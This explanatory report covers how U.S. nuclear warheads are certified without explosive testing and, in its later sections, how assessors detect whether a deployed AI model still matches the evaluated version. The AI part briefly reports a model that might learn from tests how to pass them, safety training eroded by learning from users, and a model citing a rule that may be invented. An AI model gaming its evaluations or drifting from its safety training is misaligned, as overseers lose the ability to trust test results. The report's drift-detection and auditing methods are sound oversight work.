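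The Fogbank case supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim that copying can fail after a break, even one of less than twenty years. It also supports Sims's optimism, since a new group solved the problem and came to understand one aspect of the process better than its predecessors had.

Fogbank is much weaker evidence about designers. The lost knowledge concerned production, and the staff could discover their failure by comparing the new material with what the old plant had made. A designer who misjudges how ageing affects a whole warhead has no such comparison to reveal the mistake. Fogbank shows that people can discover lost knowledge when they try to make something again, but not how many other losses have gone unnoticed.

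### Testing the experts

An assessor can begin with the record of each expert whose judgement supports a claim about a warhead. It should show what the expert predicted in writing, what happened, and how closely the experiment resembled the present question. A veteran may have predicted the results of full nuclear explosions, but the last was 34 years ago. A younger designer may have correctly predicted the results of twenty recent experiments that stopped short of a full explosion. Those successes are good evidence of skill in predicting the stages the experiments reached, but weaker evidence of skill in predicting the later ones.

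Predictions are more informative if designers commit to them before the experiment and give a range as well as a best guess. Suppose they choose ranges that they expect to contain the result nine times in ten. In 20 independent experiments, they should miss about twice. If their ranges are as good as they think, they will miss five or more times only 4% of the time, so five misses would be a reasonable threshold for doubting them. But a team that misses two times in ten, twice as often as it claims, would still have fewer than five misses 63% of the time.

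With 100 experiments, the equivalent threshold for doubt is 16 misses, and the same overconfident team would go undetected only 13% of the time. Subcritical experiments are too infrequent to provide that many results. At the NNSA's target of about three a year, even 20 would take nearly seven years. Predicting several measurements in each experiment helps less than it seems to, because one mistake can make all the predictions wrong.

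Old nuclear tests could supply more cases. An assessor could give a young team the plans for a test from the 1970s, hide the result and ask for a prediction. The two dozen or so tests that surprised their planners would be especially useful, because they would show whether the team can recognise trouble. The assessor would have to avoid famous failures, which newcomers may have heard about in training, and computer programs that had already been adjusted to fit the hidden result.

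The same exercise could supply what the interviews lacked if veterans and newcomers used the same program to predict the same obscure tests. If the veterans did no better, little knowledge would be lost when they retired, at least for tests of that kind. If they did much better, the difference would roughly measure what they know that is missing from the program and training. The comparison is possible only while enough veterans are alive and willing to take part, and only with tests they do not remember.

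Separate teams can also expose mistakes, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they share teachers, data or programs. Suppose each of two teams gets 10% of its judgements wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. If a shared source misleads both in 5% of cases, and their remaining errors are independent, both are wrong about 5.3% of the time. An assessor should therefore find out who trained each team and which old tests it used before treating their agreement as independent evidence.

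Designers' ages limit how long these comparisons will remain possible. A designer who joined at 28 in 1982, and had ten years' training by the last test, turned 72 in 2026. Someone who joined at the same age in 1999 could learn from designers with that experience but never saw a full test, and is now 55. The next newcomers will learn mostly from this second group. There is also a gap between the two groups, because Los Alamos hired only about 115 scientists and engineers from 1993 to 1996 while more than 400 left. A recruit who was 28 in those years would now be between 58 and 61, the age at which the laboratory would expect to find many of its senior experts.

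Workforce totals cannot show whether the laboratories have filled the gap. In 2024 GAO reported that the NNSA had about 1,800 federal staff overseeing more than 55,000 contractors. Neither figure separates out the designers, who numbered under a hundred even at their peak, so the laboratories could lose half of them without visibly changing the total. In July 2026 GAO recommended that the NNSA analyse its needs for scientific and engineering staff, and the agency outlined how it planned to do so. An analysis useful for judging whether knowledge has been lost would count designers by age, by the kinds of result they have predicted, and by whether their teachers had seen a nuclear test.

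The most demanding check is to make people do the work again. A factory can produce a small batch of a material before anyone needs it, without help from the staff who made the last batch, and compare the two batches. A design team can carry a problem from the first sketch to hardware that engineers can test without a nuclear explosion. Such exercises are expensive, and outsiders may reasonably suspect that they are the start of a new weapon. In 1998 Sandia planned a flight test of a guidance system for bombs and described it as a way to keep its engineers' skills sharp. Critics accused the laboratory of evading congressional limits on weapon design, and the project was abruptly cancelled.

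## Reaching a yearly verdict and deciding whether to resume full tests

Each year, the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia and the commander of U.S. Strategic Command, the military headquarters for nuclear forces, assess the warhead types for which they are responsible. Each official uses the surveillance results, the estimates of margin and the designers' judgement to decide whether any problem requires an underground nuclear test. President Clinton introduced the procedure in August 1995, when he decided to seek a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, and Congress has since made it law.

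### How the annual assessment works

Sandia Lab News' *Labs Director 'absolutely confident in the stockpile'* described the 2025 assessment at Sandia. At least one weapon of each type went through the Pantex plant in Texas, where engineers inspected components and material samples. Sandia also has a machine, the superfuge, that applies acceleration, spin, vibration and shock at the same time. Laura McGill, the laboratory's director, explained that hardware reacts differently under all four at once, so the machine can expose faults that separate tests would miss. Three independent teams made assessments before McGill signed her letter on 22 September.

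The U.S. Code requires other experts to challenge a director's judgement. Each laboratory must have at least one red team that includes people from the other two. The NNSA may also set up a "dual validation team" for a warhead, made up of experts from the design laboratory that is not in charge of it. These experts have access to all the surveillance and nuclear test data and do their own calculations and experiments. The director's report has to summarise what both teams found, so a director cannot overrule a red team without telling the President and Congress. But the red team submits its findings to the director it is criticising, and the NNSA doesn't have to create dual validation teams.

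The four reports are due by 1 December. They go to the Secretary of Energy or the Secretary of Defense, and to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates the two departments. The secretaries must send the reports unchanged to the President by 1 February, but they may add comments. The President has until 15 March to send them to Congress.

A director who considers a nuclear test necessary must specify the test and explain why nothing else would solve the problem. Every report must also list any tests that are unnecessary but "might have value", and say whether the country is ready to carry them out. The directors also judge whether their scientific tools are adequate and mention anything that made it hard to reach a sound conclusion. Outsiders would learn a lot from these answers, but the law requires everything sent to the President and Congress to be classified.

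A warhead with known faults can still receive a favourable verdict. For example, one early letter that did become public appears in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (1997), the record of a hearing. In it, Siegfried Hecker, then the director of Los Alamos, certified five types of warhead and bomb as safe and reliable without a return to nuclear testing "at this time". He also reported that some materials and components were degrading with age and that staff were still finding defects from the original manufacture, but he judged that none of these problems required a nuclear test.

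### If a director asked for a test

A director who discovers a serious problem between yearly assessments must by law report it as soon as practicable. The NNSA then has ten days to pass the report to the President, the two secretaries and the defence committees in Congress.

Only the President can order a test. Under Clinton's 1995 policy, known as Safeguard F, the two secretaries would inform the President if they could no longer certify, with high confidence, a warhead type they considered critical to deterrence. The President would then consult Congress and be prepared to withdraw from the test ban treaty under its "supreme national interest" clause to allow a test.

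A director would also have to show that a test was better than the alternatives. The commander's report must discuss whether other weapons or measures could make up for a deficient type. Bruce Tarter, Livermore's director in 1997, wanted two kinds of warhead for each missile or bomber so that one could replace the other, as the W76 and W88 can on the Trident missile. The laboratories might also replace the faulty part or restore some of the lost margin. These options are especially important because the Nevada site would need two to three years to prepare for a test, according to Tarter's 1997 estimate.

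### What thirty favourable verdicts can prove

Hecker's letter came from the second round of annual assessments, so by 2025 the laboratories had completed about thirty rounds. This record is stronger evidence if each assessment had a new chance of finding a fault.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a warhead type has a serious hidden failure, and that an assessment would find it half the time and never raise a false alarm. One favourable verdict lowers the probability of a hidden failure to 5.3%. If every assessment had an independent 50% chance of finding it, ten favourable verdicts would lower the probability to about 0.01%. But the methods may find half of such failures at the first attempt and be unable to find the rest, in which case the probability would still be 5.3% after thirty favourable verdicts.

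The real assessments fall between these cases. Newly opened weapons and new experiments provide fresh evidence each year, but another simulation fitted to the same old nuclear tests adds much less. Thirty favourable verdicts are therefore good evidence against faults that inspectors can see, but weak evidence against faults that would appear only in a nuclear explosion or that have developed since the latest inspection.

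The signatories have incentives both to vouch for a warhead and to refuse. A director who could not vouch for one would be reporting a failure of the programme that funds much of the laboratory's work. Tarter told the Senate that the ability to sign each year was a critical measure of the programme's success. That measure is circular if the people who run the programme also decide whether they can sign. But both design laboratories had long argued for nuclear testing, and in 1997 their directors still considered tests technically useful, so they had reasons to ask for one. A director who approved a warhead that later proved defective would also suffer for it. The easiest course for a director may be to report problems, say the laboratory can manage them without a nuclear test, and ask for steady funding. Hecker and Tarter both gave the Senate a version of that answer.

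James Schlesinger, a former defence and energy secretary, pointed out at the hearing that the government had asked the laboratories only how to sustain confidence in the warheads without testing, not how to maximise it. He expected confidence to decline over the decades. Directors could truthfully report every year that no test was necessary while their confidence fell, as long as it stayed above the level they needed to sign. Hecker warned his colleagues against "rising confidence but diminishing competence" as they came to depend on new computer tools.

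### The 1987 dispute over deployed warheads

The best evidence on how many faults the assessments might miss comes from the years when the United States could still test its deployed designs. In 1987, Congress was considering a bill to stop funding nuclear tests above one kiloton, the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT (Owens, *U.S. Nuclear Testing*, 1987). That October, staff at Livermore wrote two reports that reached opposite conclusions about whether the stockpile needed such tests.

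*Maintaining the U.S. Stockpile of Nuclear Weapons* (Kidder, 1987) is an abridged version of a classified study that members of Congress had requested. George Miller, Paul Brown and Carol Alonso, who held senior posts at the laboratory, wrote a report to Congress on stockpile reliability and the role of nuclear testing.

The argument centred on 14 warhead designs that had developed problems since 1958. Miller, Brown and Alonso are usually quoted as saying that about a third of the designs deployed since then needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems, and that in three-quarters of these cases only a nuclear test had revealed the problem. That would mean inspections and tests of parts had missed ten or eleven faults. Kidder concluded that this experience had "little if any relevance" to the stockpile of 1987. He judged that high confidence in the existing warheads was justified,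 and that factories could remake them without nuclear tests to check the copies.

The two sides disagreed partly about which designs were comparable. Several of the 14 had entered service around the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, when designers had little opportunity to test them. Supporters of testing saw this as a warning, and a speaker in the Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Must Test Nuclear Weapons* called the moratorium "hard experience" of trying to maintain a deterrent for three years without tests. But those cases may also show the danger of deploying a weapon before testing it properly, which would matter less for the better-tested warheads of 1987.

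The estimate depends heavily on which designs the assessor uses for comparison. If one design in three develops a fault that needs a nuclear test, the chance that none of ten independent designs will develop such a fault is less than 2%. If the assessor excludes the poorly tested designs and finds such faults in only two of the remaining thirty, that chance rises to about 50%.

The count also depends on what "needed a test" meant. With more than ten nuclear tests a year, the laboratories could use one to check a repair even when other evidence might have been enough. In 1997, for example, Tarter wrote that Livermore would have tested the W87 warhead after strengthening its structure if it had still been testing, but that he expected to certify it without a nuclear test. Some of the 14 designs may have been similar cases. But this doesn't explain the faults that only a nuclear test revealed,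 and nobody could count such faults in designs that were never tested again after deployment.

The history is therefore strong evidence that non-nuclear checks can miss serious faults, but it doesn't reliably show how often they would do so in today's warheads. Kidder had good reason to set aside poorly tested designs. But his reassurance was about the 1987 stockpile, and the warheads that remain from it have since aged almost four decades and received many new parts.

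### Small changes that add up

Kidder proposed copying proven warheads when they wore out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reports by Ray Kidder* lists a 1997 article in which he argued that this had significant advantages over the government's plans. That year, the Los Alamos Study Group accused the stewardship programme of "gratuitously creating untested designs". Schlesinger doubted that exact copying was possible. Manufacturers go out of business, production methods change and environmental rules ban some of the old chemicals, so copying can reduce the number of changes but not eliminate them.

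The B61-11, an earth-penetrating bomb, was the first modification that Los Alamos had to certify without nuclear testing. Engineers did not change the nuclear package, but the bomb had to work under very different conditions than earlier versions did. Hecker gave it an interim certification in December 1996. He expected the final one to involve more uncertainty than the laboratory had accepted for past modifications, which it had checked with nuclear tests.

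The risk can grow faster than the number of changes, because new parts may affect one another. Suppose, using invented figures, that each change has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that non-nuclear tests miss, and each pair of changes has a 0.1% chance of causing one together. Ten changes make 45 pairs, and the chance of at least one fault is about 14%. Twenty changes make 190 pairs and raise the chance to 32%. An assessor should therefore compare a refurbished warhead with the version tested in Nevada as well as with last year's version, because small changes can add up to a large departure from the tested design.

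Change has sped up. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) reported that the agency was running seven warhead modernisation programmes at once. In *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026), Williams, who heads the NNSA, told Congress that the agency would no longer define itself solely by scientific stewardship and would focus on production. It plans to start producing a new warhead, the W93, in the mid-2030s.

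Tarter doubted that anyone could certify an entirely new warhead without nuclear tests. Hecker would not have certified a new compact, high-yield warhead without them, though he thought it might be possible to certify a heavier design with large margins. By their standards, confidence in the W93 will depend heavily on how closely its nuclear package follows designs the United States has already tested.

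### The order of October 2025

On 29 October 2025, President Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Department of War, as he calls the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, noted that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear warheads. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions, and others thought he meant missile flights. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called resuming tests responsible, while Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions.

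In March 2026, Undersecretary of State Thomas DiNanno told senators that the administration had not decided what a testing programme would look like, and he did not rule out full-scale underground explosions, according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*. In May, Wright told another Senate committee that the laboratory leaders and the commander of Strategic Command had again certified the stockpile as reliable. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted him as adding that the President might have "other reasons" to order a test. It also reported that Williams opposed resuming nuclear tests and was ready to advise the White House against them.

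James Anderson and David Trachtenberg, both senior Pentagon policy officials in Trump's first term, argued in Military Times for testing. They said that the annual verdicts are human judgements, that some weapons contain parts nearly fifty years old, and that only a fraction of the old tests are relevant to today's arsenal. They compared relying on the warheads to trusting a home generator that nobody has fully tested in thirty years.

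They are right that the verdicts are judgements and that many old tests have limited relevance. But a single nuclear test cannot provide the certainty that they claimed only real-world testing can. A generator's owner can start the same machine every month and keep using it, whereas a nuclear test destroys the warhead, so an assessor still has to judge whether the remaining warheads are similar enough to the one tested. If few of the more than a thousand old tests are relevant to a particular type of warhead today, one new test of another type may not be relevant either.

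Opponents of resuming tests say that the laboratories see no technical need for nuclear explosions. The annual verdicts support this claim, but they do not show that tests would be useless, since a director can consider a test valuable but not necessary. They also do not prove that every warhead would work.

The opponents' other main argument is that rivals would gain more from new tests than the United States would. The United States carried out about half of the 2,056 nuclear tests that TASS counts worldwide. Experts told Losey that other countries would respond to American tests with their own, giving them a chance to catch up. In September 2026, Russia's foreign ministry repeated President Putin's warning that Russia would respond if the United States tested, according to Interfax's *МИД отметил, что РФ продолжает соблюдать свой добровольный мораторий на ядерные испытания*.

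DiNanno said that Russia and China already test secretly and that this put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". Both countries deny testing. Even if he is right, they could learn more from open testing. DiNanno said the Chinese tests had yields of hundreds of tons. Tarter explained in 1997 that tests of about 500 tons might be enough to certify a design similar to existing ones, but that a very different design would require several tests at significant yields. If China is limited to small explosions, open testing would therefore help it develop designs that it could not prove in secret.

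### What one successful test would add

A single success hardly changes a reliability estimate. The table shows how adding one new success to 59 successful tests of the same warhead type changes the 95% upper bound on the failure probability. The old tests either keep all their weight or lose 10% of it a year.

| What the 59 old tests are now worth | Bound before the new test | Bound after one success |
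|---|---|---|
| 59 tests | 4.95% | 4.87% |
| 21 tests, after 10 years | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| 1.6 tests, after 34 years | 84% | 68% |

The last row shows the largest change, but a bound of 68% would be of little use to an assessor. Starting again from zero, the laboratories would need 59 successes to support a claim of 95% reliability for one type. At the fastest pace of the 1980s, 18 tests a year, that would take more than three years even if they tested nothing else.

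*A Low-Threshold Test Ban Is Feasible* (Feiveson, Paine and von Hippel, 1987) proposed allowing an average of one nuclear test a year, of up to 15 kilotons, to ensure the stockpile's reliability. At that rate, collecting 59 results for one weapon type would take 59 years. An annual test would make more sense as a check on a particular repair or on the simulations.

One test can be much more informative about a simulation. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that a simulation represents an aged warhead correctly. The measured yield has a 95% chance of falling within the predicted range if the simulation is correct, and a 30% chance if it isn't. A result inside the range raises the assessor's confidence from 80% to 93%, and a result outside the range lowers it to 22%. The test may also change confidence in other warheads if their simulations use the same physics.

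The choice of warhead matters as much as the result. A warhead with a large margin, tested under normal conditions, might fall inside the predicted range 90% of the time even if the simulation was wrong. Success would then raise the assessor's confidence only from 80% to 81%. To learn more, the laboratories would need to choose an old or heavily refurbished warhead whose performance a faulty simulation would probably get wrong, and commit to a prediction before the explosion. A test ordered for political reasons would reveal little if officials chose the weapon most likely to succeed.

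Hecker had similar priorities in 1997. If the government had allowed more tests, he would have used them mainly to check new scientific tools and to certify aged or remade parts. Tarter said an explosion would have to be at least 500 tons to be useful for checking performance simulations. He also warned that even such tests would bring little benefit without a stewardship programme that could interpret the results and apply them to other cases.

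### The position in late 2026

By October 2026, the United States had not announced that it would resume nuclear explosions. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reported that Washington had not made its intentions clear. The NNSA set off an explosive in a large cavity about 300 metres underground for its September detection experiment in Nevada. A cavity weakens the seismic signal, so the experiment imitated how a country might try to hide a nuclear test.

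The test ban treaty that Clinton signed in September 1996 was still not in force thirty years later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reported that the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned in August that any return to testing could lead to reciprocal tests and an arms race. In October, Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the administration was pressing for the US and China to let each other visit their nuclear sites.

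## Checking whether a deployed AI model is still the one that was evaluated

Before relying on a published test result for an AI model, an assessor has to find out whether the deployed system still matches the model that was evaluated. Someone who uses the model over the internet sees only a name, and the company running the service can change the system behind that name. A warhead inspector, by contrast, can open the warhead, read its serial number, and look up which parts engineers have replaced.

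### How a served system departs from the evaluated model

The most direct way to change a deployed model is to change its weights. A company can train the model further, or replace it with a newer one, and keep the old name. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did this openly with deepseek-chat. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) counts ten documented releases under that name in nineteen months. A company can also compress a model to make it cheaper to run. One common method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer digits, and the rounding can change some answers.

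A deployed model's instructions, filters, tools, routing or computing budget for each answer can change without any change to its weights. Hosts can also differ in how they run the same model. Together AI, which runs other developers' models, states that it serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format, while its competitor Groq doesn't disclose the format it uses for the same weights. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, and OpenAI's own service doesn't have that filter, so the results of a safety test run through one service may not hold for the other.

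A memory of past conversations changes what a model reads before it answers, but not its weights. Learning from users would change the weights. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that would be harder to undo, because a developer can delete a harmful document from a memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

Its example is a coding assistant that refuses to explain how to exploit a security flaw. Many users who object are security professionals with a good reason to ask. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it could gradually refuse less often, even though nobody attacked it or decided to change it. New learning could also overwrite its safety training, because both are stored in the same weights. Constant testing would not fully solve this, because the model might learn from the tests how to pass them.

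The Initiative suggests limiting how far such a model may drift from its evaluated state. That limit would have to apply to the total change. If each nightly update alters the outcome of 1% of requests, twenty updates could alter as many as 20%. As with a refurbished warhead, an assessor should therefore compare today's system with the version that was tested, not only with yesterday's.

### What companies document

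*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers. Seven develop models and six host them. The audit asked whether an outsider could trace a published safety evaluation to the system that users reach, which requires three things:

- The evaluation names the exact version tested.
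- The service shows which version is answering.
- The provider explains which changes in behaviour lead it to repeat an evaluation or narrow an earlier safety claim.

None of the 13 providers documented all three.

The audit also included four small experiments on live services. In one, DeepSeek V3 behaved differently at different endpoints, the addresses where services accept requests. In another, behaviour varied with the language of the question within a single deployment. A third tracked a service for 30 days, and the fourth looked at safety responses that redirect the user instead of refusing. These results show that behaviour can depend on the host, language and date, but not that anyone changed a model after its evaluation. The evaluated version might have varied between languages in the same way. Without a public link between the evaluated and deployed versions, the audit could not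 identify the cause.

Abraham and Bucknall scored a different sample, of nine developers and seven hosts, in more detail. The table shows how many of the nine developers made each kind of information public.

| Public information | Developers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Measured safety results | 7 |
| A documented way to request one fixed version | 5 |
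| A list of the version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to match the service's answers to that evaluation | 0 |

Anthropic was the developer that named the exact version, but Abraham and Bucknall gave it only partial credit. Some of its figures for dangerous abilities were the highest results from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Customers can request a dated version of GPT-5, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI's safety report lists results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without the dated version that produced them.

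Both audits measure only what the public can check. A developer may have exact internal records that it doesn't publish, so a low score is not evidence of misconduct or of a changed model. The missing links still lower an outsider's confidence in an evaluation, whether or not the service has changed. One person scored Abraham and Bucknall's sample, though a co-author then checked the evidence.

### Version names and hashes

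The easiest check is to record the version name at each test. An assessor should request a snapshot, a name that refers to one fixed version, rather than an alias, which the provider can point at a newer version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes this risk in ChatGPT-5, which researchers tested twice under the same alias, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

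Even a matching snapshot name doesn't prove that the deployed model is the one that was evaluated, because the provider supplies the name and it may not cover the instructions, filters or hardware. *the name is not the model* compared two routes to a model that reported identical version names. About one refusal in ten on one route, and none on the other, cited a numbered rule that did not appear in the recorded instructions. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden part of the service may have supplied it, and the caller could not tell which.

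A hash, a short code calculated from a file, is stronger evidence because changing any part of the file almost certainly changes the code. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, labels each deployment with a hash and keeps old versions available. An evaluator who wrote down the hash can later request the same files, but must still trust that the host runs the files it lists. Replicate's practice shows that this is feasible, although no other company in Abraham and Bucknall's sample offered an equivalent.

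### Repeating a fixed set of questions

An assessor can also ask the same questions on a schedule. *ChatLog* (2023) did this with ChatGPT, using questions from 21 benchmarks in monthly and daily rounds. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of change between two versions:

D = requests with a different outcome / all requests

An outcome here is a category, such as answering or declining to answer. Suppose a model is given the same 500 requests before and after an update, and afterward it refuses 30 that it used to answer and answers 10 that it used to refuse. D, the share of requests whose outcome changed, is 40/500, or 8%, although the refusal rate has risen by only 4 percentage points. D cannot detect an answer that goes from right to wrong, because the category stays the same, so an assessor needs to score correctness as well.

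Some changes in a model's answers are only noise, because language models choose their words partly at random. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) wrote the best-known study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, they found that the same version disagreed with itself 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. At 7%, about 35 of 500 outcomes would differ without any update. An assessor should therefore run the questions twice on the unchanged system before measuring anything else.

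### Is a fall from 90 to 82 more than chance?

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in March and 82 in June. If each test used its own random sample of questions, the average score is 86% and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.86 × 0.14 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.049

The fall of 0.08 is 1.63 times its standard error. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 10% of the time. By the usual 5% convention, that is not enough to conclude that the model has changed.

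If both tests used the same 100 questions, the assessor can learn more by comparing the two results for each question. Questions with the same result both times don't show the direction of any change. If the model has not changed, each of the other questions is as likely to have switched from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The table gives four combinations of switches that would lower the score from 90 to 82, and how often chance would produce a split at least as uneven.

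| Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 2 | 3.9% |
| 14 | 6 | 12% |
| 18 | 10 | 18% |

The same two totals can be either strong or weak evidence that the model has changed. An assessor who has only the published totals cannot tell which, so evaluators should keep the result for every question.

A difference that isn't significant at the 5% level doesn't show that the model is unchanged either, because the test may be too small. If each test uses fresh questions, the assessor needs about 300 questions per test for an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 90% to 82%.

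Frequent checks can raise false alarms even when the model has not changed. An assessor who makes 52 independent weekly comparisons at the 5% threshold has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses e-values, a running measure of evidence that an assessor can check at any time, to limit this risk. If nothing has changed, the chance that a suitable running e-value ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

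### When a changed habit looked like lost ability

Chen and colleagues compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. In the first version of their paper, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had got worse.

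The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that all 500 test numbers were prime. A model that couldn't recognise a prime would therefore score 100% if it always answered "yes" and zero if it always answered "no". The critics tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. The critics concluded that all four versions were guessing and equally bad at the task.

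Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test. On the expanded test, GPT-4's score fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version called nearly every number composite, and half the numbers were prime, so it scored about 50%.

The March version scored 84% in Chen and colleagues' test, but the critics found that it was guessing, and the choice of composite numbers probably explains much of the difference. Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 95% of composites have a factor below 30. Many are even or end in 5, which the March version could notice. The critics removed every number with a factor below 30 to rule out such shortcuts. The March version could therefore recognise some easy composites, but the 84% doesn't show that it could test whether a number was prime.

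The size of the gap also depended on the prompt, which asked the model to reason step by step. The March version did this but the June version mostly didn't, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that instruction, the gap was much smaller, with the March version scoring 59.6% and the June version 51.0%.

Users were still worse off, because a prompt that worked in March no longer worked in June, but a change in behaviour doesn't prove a loss of ability. The critics explain that models gain most of their abilities in expensive early training, which developers rarely repeat, while later, cheaper fine-tuning changes how models respond to a given prompt. A different prompt might have brought the reasoning back. The distinction between behaviour and ability is especially important in tests for dangerous abilities, because a model that has started to refuse a task may still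 be able to do it.

A better test would have used more than one prompt and included both primes and composites from the start, with the errors on each reported separately.

### Comparing samples of text

A model can change while its score on a fixed set of questions stays the same. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a method that compares the text of answers without needing to know which are correct. An assessor collects several answers to each prompt from both a reference model and the deployed service, then tests whether two answers from different sources resemble each other less than two from the same source.

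The simplest version counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, a word or part of a word. Suppose two reference answers match in 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. An answer from one and an answer from the other match in only 9. The distance between the two sources is then

12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6

If the sources were the same, the distance would be close to zero. To judge whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the assessor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups are at least 6 apart.

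Gao and colleagues first tried this on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts, ten answers per prompt from each source, and a 5% false-alarm rate. The median detection rate for compressed and watermarked models was 77.4%. The test detected the mildest compression, which halves the precision of the weights, much less often. When a model had been fine-tuned on a small set of computer code, the test detected the change from its answers to unrelated Wikipedia prompts more than half the time.

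They then tested 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, run by nine companies and each serving one of four Llama models whose original weights Meta had published. At 11 endpoints, the text differed from what Meta's weights produced at either of two accepted precisions. At the 1% threshold they used, chance should produce fewer than one false alarm among 31 endpoints. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

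Text that differs from the original model's is not always worse. On coding problems, the distance between two sources was only moderately related to the gap in their accuracy. But some differences were large, and one Llama model served by Perplexity differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and reports that the company did not see the results before publication. Gao and colleagues released their software so others can repeat the tests.

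Llama was convenient to check because anyone could download the reference model. With a closed model, an assessor can compare the service's current answers only with its earlier ones. The assessor can then detect a change since those earlier answers were collected, but can link the deployed model to the published evaluation only if someone saved answers from the evaluated version.

### Newer tests and their limits

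Later methods need less text. Some services report a log probability for each candidate token, a measure of how likely the model was to choose it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used these numbers to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers hourly for more than four months. It identified 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. 34 of the changes affected models with published weights, which users might have expected to stay the same.

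The providers did not confirm these changes. Two declined to give details, though one, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly. The method compares each day or so of readings with the next, so it detects sudden changes better than slow drift. It works only with services that report log probabilities.

Another technique, B3IT, needs only the visible answer. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first, so even a small change in the model can alter which is more likely. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes the trade-off in such tests between false alarms, missed changes and cost.

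Detecting a difference doesn't show what caused it. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that when a provider adds its own instructions, text comparisons can wrongly suggest that the provider has substituted another model. Although the weights are unchanged in that case, the served system may still differ from the evaluated one.

A test that finds no difference can still have missed a change. If an update changes the response to one request in a thousand, 250 random requests have only a 22% chance of including an affected one. Assessors worried about rare or dangerous behaviour should therefore choose questions that target it, since everyday prompts may never trigger the filter that changed. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* argues on theoretical grounds that tests of a model's visible answers cannot guarantee that the model will stay safe after its next update, however well it behaves now.

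Outsiders may also lack permission to run these tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms that either restricted benchmarking or were broad enough to discourage it.

### When the evaluated version has been withdrawn

After a developer retires a model, another company sometimes still serves it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it for another 143 days. Cohere's command-r-03-2024 stayed on Bedrock for 338 days after Cohere withdrew it. If the developer published the weights, an assessor can download and run them. Either way, the assessor can repeat the evaluation, but the new host's filters and numerical precision may differ from the original service's.

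If no copy is available, saved answers are the next best evidence. The assessor can send the original prompts to the current service, with the same settings, and compare the new answers with the old ones. Close agreement supports relying on the old result, but only to the extent that the test could have detected a change. If the answers clearly differ, the assessor needs new tests, because the difference doesn't show whether the new version is safer or more dangerous. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that researchers who rely on hosted models attach a small set of repeatable checks to their papers.

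An assessor who knows that a developer is about to withdraw a model version can ask it and its successor the same questions while both are available. This directly measures how much they differ and helps the assessor judge how much weight to give the old result. After the withdrawal, only the developer may be able to repeat the comparison.

Without a surviving copy, saved answers or an overlap between versions, the old score still describes the old model. *Version Drift* recommends marking each published result as current for a named version, provisional for a successor until someone runs targeted tests, or expired because the version is no longer available. A provisional result might be good enough for choosing a tool that drafts routine letters, but if a system could cause serious harm, the assessor should evaluate the successor afresh.

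## Deciding when an AI test result has expired

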